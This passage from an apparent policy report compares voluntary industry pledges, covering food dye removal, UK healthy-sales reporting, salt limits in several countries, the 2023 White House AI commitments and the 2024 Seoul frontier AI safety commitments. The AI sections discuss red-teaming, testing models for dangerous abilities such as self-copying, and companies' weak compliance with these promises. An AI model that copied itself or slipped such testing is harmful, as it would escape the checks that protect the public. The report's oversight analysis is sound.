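Because there is no joint agreement, people can check only the commitments that companies and trade bodies made separately. The FDA began listing these in August 2025, with 16 names, according to Food Processing's *FDA’s Online List of Processors Removing Color Additives* (2025). These are some of the larger companies listed in the FDA's *Tracking Food Industry Pledges to Remove Petroleum Based Food Dyes* in late November 2026.

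| Company | What it promised | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyson Foods | Remove the dyes from its products | End of May 2025 | Complete |
| Nestlé USA | Remove them from all US food and drink | Mid-2026 | Complete |
| Campbell's | Stop making any food or drink with them | Second half of its 2026 financial year | Complete |
| Mars | Offer some products without them | Starting in 2026 | Complete |
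| PepsiCo | Launch new Cheetos and Doritos without them | None given | Complete |
| WK Kellogg | Remove them from existing foods | End of 2026 | In progress |
| Walmart | Remove them from its own-brand food | January 2027 | In progress |
| General Mills | Remove them from cereals and school food, then from all US retail products | Summer 2026, then end of 2027 | In progress |
| Kraft Heinz | Remove them from its products | End of 2027 | In progress |
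| Mondelēz | Switch US products to other colours | None given | In progress |

Of the 20 unfinished entries, four were due by the end of 2026, the deadline HHS had announced. Another 13 had later final deadlines and three had none, so most of these companies can keep their promises in full and still miss the HHS deadline. The FDA's goal for the six dyes is now the end of 2027, a year later than HHS first announced.

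Nearly a year after the announcement, companies had completed only four of 23 pledges, according to The Food Institute's *The Latest in the War on Food Dyes*. Progress then sped up, and some of the later completions, such as those of Campbell's and Nestlé USA, are substantial. *Nestlé to axe artificial colours worldwide in industry first* (Eastlake, 2026) reports that Nestlé has since promised to remove artificial colours from its products worldwide by the end of 2026.

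But a count of completed pledges exaggerates how much has changed. PepsiCo completed its pledge by launching new snacks while planning to keep selling the dyed originals. The burger chain In-N-Out changed a milkshake and a lemonade. J.T.M. Food Group is listed only as not using the dyes. Tyson's deadline came less than six weeks after the government's announcement, so the company had probably begun the work before then. These actions may be useful, but little of the credit for them belongs to the understanding.

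The list also leaves out companies that promised nothing. In an early count, CSPI found that a third of the 24 largest food companies had no public plan to remove the dyes. The National Confectioners Association, whose members include Haribo and Mars Wrigley, said only that they would follow regulatory guidance, according to CSPI's *Synthetic Dyes Corporate Commitment Tracker*. The Consumer Brands Association is on the list, but outside schools it promised only to "encourage" manufacturers to stop using the dyes by the end of 2027. Soon after this pledge, Makary declared "Promises made, promises kept" in an FDA statement.

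The FDA does not explain how it decides that a pledge is complete. That matters less here than it did for the calorie pledge, because American labels must list these dyes by name, so anyone can check whether a cereal contains Red 40. Checking whether a company had sold fewer calories took a team of researchers and two commercial databases.

### Mars and the promise of 2016

Companies broke earlier promises about dyes even though those promises were easy to check. In 2016 Mars pledged to remove artificial colours from all its food within five years, according to CSPI. It missed that goal, and in 2021 it said only its dinnertime foods would go without synthetic colours. M&M's and Skittles kept their dyes, and Mars said American consumers were not concerned about the dyes.

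Kellogg's made a similar promise in 2015, with a deadline of 2018 for its cereals and snack bars. Froot Loops still contained four synthetic dyes in 2025. The company blamed its customers too, saying that naturally coloured cereals had been more popular in Canada than in the United States.

Customers may really have been the problem, because they can see that a sweet is a duller red more easily than they can taste a small cut in salt. Surveys now suggest that Americans want the change, and Inklebarger (2026), in *FDA tracks progress as brands ditch artificial colors*, reports that 67% say synthetic colours concern them. But survey answers are a poor guide to what people will buy.

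CSPI says Mars made a concerted effort to remove artificial colours in Europe, where foods with certain artificial dyes must carry a warning label, but left them in its American sweets. European tastes may also differ, so the label may not fully explain this, but Mars clearly knew how to make sweets without these dyes.

Mars's new American pledge is much narrower than the one it made in 2016. It promised only to offer some products without the dyes, starting in 2026. *Mars' new candy options underlines challenge on dyes* (Best, 2026) reports that the company announced four such products that June. Dye-free versions of M&M's, Skittles and Starburst followed in August, according to ABC News' *M&M's, Skittles and Starburst debut versions without artificial food dyes* (2026). The FDA lists the pledge as complete, although the pledge allows Mars to keep selling the dyed versions.

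## From voluntary targets to law in the UK, South Africa and elsewhere

In July 2025 the UK government promised to make large food companies report how healthy their sales are, with targets to follow. Sixteen months later it had not published the consultation that has to come before the law, although many food companies were by then asking for the law.

South Africa has had legal limits on salt since 2016. Salt intake there seems to have fallen, though most bread was still over the limit at about the time the law took effect. The Netherlands and Australia relied mainly on voluntary targets. Companies in both countries reduced the salt in some foods, but a Dutch study found that adults ate as much salt in 2015 as in 2006.

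### How the UK came to promise a law

By 2025 many British politicians had lost patience with voluntary targets. In March of that year, a member of a House of Lords committee on diet and obesity told other peers that governments had produced 14 obesity strategies and about 700 policies over 30 years, while obesity soared. The member said the policies had failed because they were piecemeal, relied on personal choice, and set voluntary targets instead of mandatory ones, and named the soft drinks levy as the exception (Parallel Parliament, *Food, Diet and Obesity Committee Report*, 2025).

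Henry Dimbleby, who wrote an independent review of food policy for the government, proposed compulsory reporting in 2021. Officials and companies then spent two years working out what companies should report, in a group called the Food Data Transparency Partnership. By February 2024, according to The Grocer, they had a plan for companies to voluntarily publish figures such as the share of their sales that came from foods high in fat, sugar or salt. The plan's backers included Tesco, Sainsbury's, Nestlé and Mars.

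In May 2025 Ken Murphy, Tesco's chief executive, wrote to the health secretary, Wes Streeting, asking for compulsory reporting. Most other big supermarkets then backed the idea. The government announced the policy within weeks and included it in its ten-year health plan that July.

Under the plan, all large food businesses will report on their healthy food sales, and the government will then set targets for making sales healthier. Companies can meet the targets however they like, for example by changing recipes, discounting healthier food or rearranging their shops. The UK government's *Healthy food revolution to tackle obesity epidemic* quotes the head of the charity Nesta as saying that the targets policy could lower obesity rates by a fifth. Nesta developed the policy, and its projection presumably depends on the targets, since a company can report poor figures every year without improving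 them.

### The timetable

The dates have slipped several times.

| Date | What officials said or did |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Promised compulsory reporting, then targets |
| Late 2025 | Planned a consultation for March 2026, with the law in force from 2029 at the earliest and targets left to the next Parliament |
| March 2026 | Expected a consultation "later in the year" |
| Early June 2026 | Promised a consultation before 17 July |
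| 10 June 2026 | Promised a consultation "soon", with reporting in force no later than 2029 |
| 12 November 2026 | Still had not published the consultation |

Baroness Merron, a health minister, made the last promise in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Officials had earlier said 2029 was the earliest possible date, but Merron made it the latest, so the timetable now leaves no room for delay. Streeting had left the health department by the time she answered.

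The targets are less certain than the reporting because they depend on the next government. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that reporting becomes law, and a 50% chance that the next government then sets targets. The chance of targets is 40%, which is below the 46% threat a firm needed in the earlier invented example before it was worth acting voluntarily.

No regulator has yet been chosen to enforce the law either. Ministers have suggested the Food Standards Agency, which ran the salt programme in its early years. *Healthier Food Targets and Reporting (HFTR)* (Chaudhary, Cooper and Holmes, 2026) told the agency's board in March that the agency would need new staff and probably new computer systems. Ministers had not provided any money at that point.

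In July 2026 the House of Commons health committee complained that it had seen no progress in the year since the announcement. According to Beyond the Vote's *3rd Report* (2026), a summary of the committee's findings, the MPs wanted reporting to begin immediately. They also wanted binding targets for supermarkets within 12 months and for the rest of the industry by the end of this Parliament, with fines on a sliding scale.

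In November, 68 health organisations and experts wrote to the health secretary to ask for the consultation and a firm timetable. They argued that compulsory reporting and targets would give companies more certainty to invest in healthier products (Obesity Health Alliance, *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time*, 2026). The delay gives companies less certainty, because they cannot plan for a target without knowing what it will measure.

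### Why companies ask for a mandate

The supermarkets' main argument is that the same rules should apply to all competitors. Without common rules, a company that acts before its rivals faces what the government calls a "first mover disadvantage". Simon Roberts, the chief executive of Sainsbury's, said the rules had to cover the whole food sector to have a lasting effect.

Companies therefore care about who else the law will cover. Nesta suggested covering supermarkets first and adding chains such as Greggs and Starbucks later, and The Grocer reports that retail bosses reacted angrily. Manufacturers also want the law to cover hospitality.

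The supermarkets told MPs that they supported compulsory reporting but opposed enforcement by fines, according to Beyond the Vote. Without fines or some other sanction, a company with embarrassing figures could choose not to report them, much as 43 companies avoided being named in the sugar programme by never replying to officials. Retail leaders have also warned that supplying the data for reporting and targets would cost the industry tens of millions of pounds.

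The Food and Drink Federation, which represents manufacturers, once opposed compulsory reporting, but by June 2026 it was telling the government to "get on with" it. Its *Shaping a healthier nation* (2026) argues that standardised figures would encourage companies to develop healthier products and help the government learn which of its policies work.

The federation also had another reason to prefer reporting: it wanted to stop a different policy. The government uses a formula called the nutrient profiling model to decide which foods are "less healthy" and so face restrictions on advertising and promotion. The formula adds points for sugar, salt and saturated fat, among other things, and subtracts points for fibre and fruit. Lower scores are healthier, and the cut-off for food is 4. The current version dates from 2004.

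In January 2026 the government published an updated version, which is much stricter about sugar. It counts free sugars instead of total sugars and reflects newer advice that free sugars should provide no more than 5% of a person's energy. In March the government began consulting on whether to apply this version to the existing restrictions.

The federation asked the government to pause the new model and bring forward compulsory reporting instead. It warned that the restrictions would apply to hundreds or possibly thousands of products that companies had reformulated to avoid them. It cited Mr Kipling Delicious & Light, a cake range with 30% less sugar that took Premier Foods three years to develop.

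This complaint resembles the one about "moving the goalposts" that drinks companies made when ministers lowered the levy's threshold, and it has some merit. If the government keeps changing its definition of healthy food, companies have less reason to spend money meeting it. The federation said in October that an "unstable" policy environment was deterring investment (West, 2026, *FDF urges Downing Street to halt changes to NPM model*). But companies have known about the new model since 2018. They may have expected it never to take effect, because an earlier government had shelved it.

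The Food and Drink Federation also says that officials redesigned the model without consulting industry. In its *FDF response to Health and Social Committee report* (2026), it rejects excluding manufacturers from discussions of health policy, arguing that officials lack the expertise to tell whether a policy is workable. The Responsibility Deal shows the risk of relying on industry's expertise. Food businesses helped to draft its calorie pledge, and by the end they no longer had to supply any numbers.

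### The five companies that promised to report early

In September 2026 Carlsberg Britvic, Danone North Europe, KP Snacks, Nomad Foods and Premier Foods promised to start reporting in 2027, before any law required it. They also asked the government to make all food and drink businesses report during this Parliament. The federation's chief executive, Karen Betts, said these companies could test the best ways to collect and publish the data, according to Retail Times' *Food and drink manufacturers lead push for world-first healthy food sales reporting* (2026).

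According to FoodBev Media's *UK food and drink manufacturers to publish healthy food sales data*, each company will publish the sales-weighted average score of the products it sold in 2026. The companies will use the 2004 model because, they say, switching to the more complex new one would take too long.

Some in the industry suspect another motive. Premier had already published its figures in its annual report, shortly before the consultation on the new model closed. An unnamed source told The Grocer that this was "clearly a tactic" to make the government shelve the new model. Ministers may find it harder to replace the old scale if companies can show years of progress on it. The source offered no proof, but the companies have an interest in keeping the scale that makes their products look better.

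The promise also adds less than it seems to, because Betts said the companies would report data they already held. Premier had just reported, and since 2017 Nomad has disclosed the share of its sales that comes from healthy products, according to Industrial News' *Nomad Foods announces new industry-leading commitment to nutrition transparency*. For these two companies, at least, the main gain is that their figures will be easier to compare with those of the other three.

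Still, five sets of comparable figures would be useful, and they weaken the argument that reporting is too difficult. Katharine Jenner, who runs the Obesity Health Alliance, said Premier's report showed that reporting was "not the huge, unachievable task" that some in the industry had claimed.

### How companies can game the figures

The choice of measure can change how healthy a company looks. Premier reported that products outside the "less healthy" category had grown from 53% to 60% of its sales by volume in three years. Its average score had improved from 7.26 to 6.78, but remained well above the cut-off of 4. The average would fail the test even though most of Premier's sales pass, because the products that fail do so by a wide margin.

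The Food Foundation's *Healthy food sales reporting* examines how companies could improve each of the usual measures without making people's diets much healthier.

| Measure | How a company could improve it |
|---|---|
| Healthy share of sales by weight | Sell more water and diet drinks |
| Average score, weighted by tonnes sold | Sell more water and diet drinks |
| Healthy share of items sold | Sell healthy food in smaller packs |
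| Healthy share of revenue | Change prices |
| Healthy share of own-brand sales | Sell more unhealthy food from other brands |
| Healthy share of the own-brand range | Add healthy products, whether or not people buy them |

Drinks distort measures based on sales weight because they are heavy. Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes of biscuits with a score of 20 and 100 tonnes of diet cola with a score of 0. Its average score is 10, and half of its sales are healthy. If its diet cola sales then rise to 300 tonnes, its average falls to 5 and its healthy share rises to 75%, even though it sells as many biscuits as before. Reporting food and drink separately would prevent this.

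The Food Foundation nevertheless prefers the two measures based on weight, as long as they cover every brand a company sells. The five manufacturers have chosen one of these, the average score. This measure suits makers of sweets and cakes because they can show progress even if most of their products will never pass the test, but it also gives them a reason to improve those products.

Companies that report voluntarily have not agreed on a measure. Sainsbury's reports sales of healthy food by weight and uses its own definition of healthy, while Tesco counts items sold and uses the government's model. Tesco counts a six-pack of small yogurts as one sale, the same as a one-kilogram tub. Shoppers and investors therefore can't use these figures to tell which supermarket sells healthier food.

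More companies are reporting, though. Of the 37 large food businesses that the Food Foundation assesses, 18 now publish figures on healthy sales or have set a sales target. In 2023 only seven did, all of them retailers, but that count left out manufacturers. None of the restaurant chains it assesses publishes such figures. The charity attributes the increase to investor pressure and to the government's work on a mandate, which companies expected to become law. If the charity is right, the threat of a law has already had some effect, and companies may lose interest if the law is delayed further.

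A mandate can also fail because it uses a poor measure. Since 2022 large English shops have had to keep less healthy foods out of prominent places such as the ends of aisles, with a 2004 nutrient profiling model used to decide which foods count. The Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) reports a check of these displays in one Tesco superstore. Researchers estimated that 45 of the 68 products covered by the rules, including cakes, biscuits and sugary drinks, passed the 2004 model but would fail the new one. Those products were there legally, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have removed them. However, one shop is a tiny sample, and the alliance campaigns for the new model.

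### South Africa's legal limits on salt

South Africa limited the salt in food directly, without a reporting stage. In 2013 its health department published maximum sodium levels for 13 kinds of food, including bread, breakfast cereals, crisps and sausages. Companies had until June 2016 to meet the first set of limits and until June 2019 to meet a stricter set. The limit for bread was 400 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams at first, then 380.

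Peters, Dunford and colleagues (2017) checked the labels of 1,851 products covered by the law for their paper *The sodium content of processed foods in South Africa during the introduction of mandatory sodium limits*. They collected the labels between June 2015 and August 2016, so most of their data come from the last year before the limits applied.

| Food | Share of products within the 2016 limit |
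|---|---|
| All foods covered by the law | 67% |
| Raw sausages | 45% |
| Salt and vinegar snacks | 42% |
| Potato crisps | 41% |
| Bread | 27% |

Bread, one of the main sources of salt in South African diets, did worst. Most of the products did not have to comply yet, so these figures do not show that companies broke the law. Some bakers may have waited until the last moment because they feared losing customers to rivals selling saltier bread. About half of the products over the limit exceeded it by less than 25%.

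People seem to have eaten less salt afterwards. Charlton, Corso and colleagues compared 24-hour urine samples from 2015 with samples from 2018 and 2019, and found that salt intake had fallen by roughly a gram a day (*Effect of South Africa's interim mandatory salt reduction programme*, 2021). Strauss-Kruger and colleagues also found a fall among healthy young adults (*Early evidence for the effectiveness of South Africa's legislation on salt restriction in foods*, 2023).

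That is a large fall for so short a time. In Laverty and colleagues' analysis of the UK's earlier and more successful years, men's intake took about five years to fall by a gram. But the South African law applied to the whole country at once, so neither study of it had an unaffected comparison group, and something else may have caused part of the fall.

South Africa's limits were not especially strict. The 2019 limit for bread is equivalent to about 0.95 grams of salt per 100 grams. The average loaf in British supermarkets contained 0.93 grams in 2020, under a voluntary target that bakers were missing. The comparison is imperfect because the South African figure is a maximum and the British one is an average, and a typical South African loaf may be well below the limit. Even so, governments may have to set compulsory limits at a level most companies can reach, while voluntary targets can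 be more ambitious because nobody has to meet them.

### Salt in Dutch and Australian food

The Netherlands has a legal maximum for salt in bread, which the government lowered in steps, and in 2014 it also made a voluntary agreement with industry on other foods. Temme, Hendriksen and colleagues (2017), in *Salt Reductions in Some Foods in The Netherlands*, found that certain types of bread contained 19% less salt in 2016 than in 2011. Salt also fell by 12% to 26% in some sauces, soups, tinned vegetables and crisps, but it did not change significantly in most other foods.

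The researchers also collected 24-hour urine samples from about 300 adults in each of 2006, 2010 and 2015. Salt intake did not change. In 2015 the median was 9.7 grams a day for men and 7.4 for women, against a recommended maximum of 6.

The Dutch result doesn't rule out a small benefit from less salty bread. If bread supplied a quarter of people's salt, cutting bread's salt by 19% would lower their intake by just under 5%, or about 0.4 grams a day. Even the latest UK urine survey, with about twice as many people, could not reliably detect a fall of less than about half a gram. The Dutch samples also all came from one small town, and companies may have made some of their cuts after the last samples were taken in 2015. But the study suggests that lowering salt in a few foods, whether by law or by agreement, is not enough to bring intake close to the recommended level.

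Australia kept to voluntary targets. Its Food and Health Dialogue, which began in 2009, brought together government, food companies and health groups. It reached only part of the market and covered few foods. In its first four years it set targets in only 11 of 124 possible areas, according to *A systematic interim assessment of the Australian Government's Food and Health Dialogue* (Elliott, Trevena and colleagues, 2014).

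Recipes improved where the Dialogue did set targets. *An evaluation of the effects of the Australian Food and Health Dialogue targets* (Trevena, Neal and colleagues, 2014) compared labels from 2010 and 2013.

| Food | Sodium in 2010 (mg per 100 g) | Sodium in 2013 (mg per 100 g) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 454 | 415 | −9% |
| Breakfast cereals | 316 | 237 | −25% |
| Bacon, ham and cured meats | 1,215 | 1,114 | −8% |

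The share of Australian breads that met the voluntary target of 400 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams rose from 42% to 67%. South Africa's first legal limit was the same, but only 27% of breads met it at about the time it took effect. A legal limit therefore does not guarantee that companies will be ready for it. The comparison does not prove that the voluntary approach worked better, because Australian bakers may have started with less salty bread.

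Trevena and colleagues also found that companies that had publicly committed to the targets cut salt by about as much as those that had not. The whole industry may have been cutting salt anyway, in which case the promises added nothing. Or the targets may have influenced every company. For example, a baker who had promised nothing might still not have wanted to sell the saltiest loaf. The study had no comparison group without targets, so it does not show which explanation is right.

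In 2015 the government replaced the Dialogue with the Healthy Food Partnership, which later set new targets, also voluntary, for salt, sugar and saturated fat.

### Regulatory scaffolding

Magnusson and Reeve studied the Australian and British salt programmes and concluded that governments should not have to choose between voluntary targets and legal limits at the start. They propose "regulatory scaffolding", in which government starts with voluntary targets and adds legal supports one at a time, up to legal limits, only where companies fall short.

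This approach is attractive partly for political reasons. Food companies that say they are willing to cut salt can hardly object to a programme that leaves them alone as long as they do. A government that could not get a salt law through Parliament today might be able to pass a reporting duty. The reports would then give it evidence that the Responsibility Deal never supplied, which it could use to justify a stricter law.

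Companies missed many of Britain's 2017 salt targets, and the government let the targets expire. Magnusson and Reeve's scheme would instead have required warning labels on products over the limits and, if that had not worked, enforceable agreements for the worst manufacturers.

The reporting plan is a little like the scaffolding model, because it starts with a duty to publish and adds targets later. But the government has not said what results would lead to stricter rules, or what would happen to a company that missed its target. The MPs' proposal, with fines that rise on a sliding scale, is closer to the model.

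Scaffolding also requires a government to refrain from regulating when companies meet their voluntary targets, and companies must find that promise as believable as the threat of regulation. The UK decided to tax milk drinks after their makers had beaten the voluntary target, which may make other companies doubt such promises.

Magnusson and Reeve's scheme is still a proposal. The closest thing to a test of it in Australia is the Health Star Rating, which deals with labels rather than salt. It scores packaged food from half a star to five stars and has been voluntary since 2014. Ministers set a target for companies to put it on 70% of eligible products by November 2025 and warned that they would consider making it compulsory if companies fell short. Companies missed the target by a wide margin. Ministers have since moved towards a mandate, and the proposal was in a second consultation when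 they met on 4 December 2026, according to Food Processing's *Food Ministers' Meeting in December*.

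## The 2023 White House AI commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House about testing, securing and reporting on their models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises had no numerical targets or deadlines, and the government did not set up a way to check whether companies kept them. Researchers who reviewed what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 found evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised.

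### What the companies promised

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, prioritise research on harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

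The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains some fairly specific commitments. For example, companies must limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it. Much of the rest is loose. Companies agree to "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. It is hard to see how a company could clearly break such promises.

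The testing promise concerns red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful so that the company can fix the problem. The text lists risks to examine, such as help with weapons or hacking and a model's ability to copy itself, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it also doesn't explain how the results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore keep this promise even if it found a dangerous ability and released the model anyway.

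The linguist Emily Bender suggested that the commitments' vagueness reflected what the companies were willing to accept, according to Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*. Her suggestion is a guess about private negotiations, but it is plausible because any company could have refused to sign.

The July text also covered very few models. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. These promises therefore covered none of the models the companies had already released when they signed. Under them, a company could have released a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without any red-teaming.

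The second group of signatories was Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most of them were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, so the July promises might never have applied to them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. But it added that companies had to examine the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and that their red-teaming had to be consistent with their contracts.

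Both versions were meant to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The July document called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action. The administration was also preparing an executive order on AI and said it would pursue legislation.

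Bender doubted that a divided Congress would pass much. If the companies doubted it too, the loose wording fits Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a weak threat of legislation leads to an agreement that requires little.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model at the time.

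Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so the commitments left a lot of room for interpretation.

Red-teaming, for example, is scored on three indicators. A company gets one point if its own staff test for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. It gets a second if it runs an organised exercise with outside experts, and a third if its testing covers every risk listed in the commitment.

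| Company | Tests by staff | Tests by outsiders | Covers every listed risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Apple | No | No | No | 0% |

Google missed the third point because its report on its Gemini models did not cover how a model interacts with other systems and uses tools. Microsoft described building up its capacity for outside testing but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models. Its testing framework also left out self-replication. Apple described red-teaming by staff and outsiders, but it got no points because it did not say which risks they examined or give enough detail about the outsiders' work.

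These are the average scores for each commitment:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI on major problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

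The companies scored 53% on average across all 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

The highest average, for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because Wang and colleagues automatically gave full marks to the half of the companies that did not make models that produce sound or images. Palantir also got full marks automatically for protecting model weights, because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Half of Palantir's 14 points were automatic. Without automatic points, the 16 companies together met about 50% of the indicators that applied to them.

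The study gives two averages for protecting model weights because it counts Palantir differently in each. The abstract gives 17%, counting Palantir as zero, while the detailed results give 23%, counting it as 100%. Either way, no company earned full marks for describing how it protected its own weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft came closest, with 67% each.

### What the scores can't show

A company may have scored low only because it disclosed little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no points for them because it had not shown that they covered the required risks.

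Companies can most easily defend silence about how they protect model weights, because details of their security could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can evidently disclose something. The low average is weak evidence that companies leave their weights unprotected, and much stronger evidence that the public can't tell whether they do.

Eight companies got no points for rewarding outsiders. Not publicizing a reward scheme is a poor excuse for the low scores in this category, because such a scheme only works if people know about it.

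A high score may also be too generous, because the researchers scored the companies' own statements and nobody checked whether those were true. They gave OpenAI full marks for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and said it included problems with its models, citing OpenAI's 2023 announcement. In July 2024, however, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the scheme excluded such problems, citing the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. OpenAI may have changed the scheme before the end of 2024, but a 2023 announcement can't show that.

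Transformer also recounted a whistleblower's claim, first reported by the Washington Post, that OpenAI had rushed through its testing of GPT-4o in one week. The whistleblower said, "We basically failed at the process." The scoring rules excluded leaks and news reports, and OpenAI's red-teaming score was based on a later model.

Companies could earn some points by doing very little. Cohere and Stability AI each got the point for outside testing by taking part in a public red-teaming event in 2023. The commitment was to test every major new model within its scope, but the study scored these two companies on flagship models released in 2024, after the event.

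The scores also don't measure additionality, which the evaluators of England's Responsibility Deal tried to judge. Some of the credited work predated the promises. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children with a task force announced in 2019, and the evidence for Meta's work on climate change and AI education dates from 2022. The law firm Slaughter and May had noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would already be red-teaming their models before release.

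The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, is the best candidate for an effect of the commitments. The commitments required companies to set up or join such a forum, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched this one five days after the announcement, as Ee and O'Brien noted. The companies must have planned it earlier, perhaps during the talks with the White House, but they may have set it up even without the commitments.

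### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Counting only the indicators that applied to each company widens the gap from 24 percentage points to about 30, because the later group got more automatic points for indicators that didn't apply.

Time probably explains little of this gap. The second group signed only two months after the first, and both had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. (Apple had only about five months, which may partly explain its score.) Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fit the promises better. If so, the gap is due more to which companies signed first than to any effect of signing.

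Inflection's score supports this explanation. The company signed in July 2023 but scored only 37%, below the later group's average. The other six early signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and they had the six highest scores. Membership itself satisfied two indicators, which added about 7 percentage points to each of their scores. That is a small part of the gap between the averages for forum members (74%) and everyone else (41%).

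The first group's members were either very large technology companies or developers that specialised in frontier models, so they were likely to have more safety staff and to publish more than the September group. Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) describes the company and the other seven members of the September group as "enterprise AI companies", meaning that they mainly sell to businesses.

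The scoring was also slightly unfair to the later group. For the indicator on covering every listed risk, the researchers used the July wording, without the September qualification about relevance. A test of self-replication, for example, makes little sense for Adobe's flagship, an image generator. But this could have affected only one of the 30 indicators for each later signatory.

### Recommendations and the change of administration

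Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want promises to fit what each company does, so that a company that builds no models doesn't promise to protect model weights. They want the public to be able to verify compliance. For example, companies could publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

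Such reports would make silence easier to interpret, but companies would still be describing their own work. The Responsibility Deal also required yearly reports, and many contained no figures that anyone could check. Companies would need to include evidence that outsiders could test, such as red-teaming results, or give independent testers access.

In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments. By their own terms, the commitments would continue until regulation replaced them. But the administration that had obtained them had left office, and its announcements are now on an archive website that is no longer updated.

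In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Removing the commitments from the website did not in itself break them, but it made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to them.

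Anthropic again has a page about its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026. Wang and colleagues praised an earlier version for listing every promise alongside what the company had done about it. Anthropic now arranges the page by subject because, it says, the core requirements of its commitments overlap considerably. That is reasonable for a company that has signed several agreements, but it probably makes the 2023 promises harder to check one by one.

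## The Seoul commitments and companies' own safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set. By early 2026 ten had published a framework. Two of these, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also weakened their promises for cases where a competitor was less careful. But in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, which its policy does not appear to have required.

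### What the companies promised in Seoul

The signatories included most of the big American developers, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates also signed. All reaffirmed, in slightly different words, the eight promises the White House obtained in 2023.

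The new promises were more demanding. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies had to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

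Unlike the White House promises, this one had a deadline, and anyone could see whether a company had met it. The main weakness is that companies choose their own thresholds, as if each baker picked its own salt limit. Governments may contribute "as appropriate". The text requires that people can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it lets companies define thresholds using any "relevant risk factors", so a company could argue that its threshold should depend on how much danger its rivals' models already pose.

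Developers' earlier conduct already gave some reason for doubt. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How a safety framework works

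Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It consists of rules that require the company to have certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

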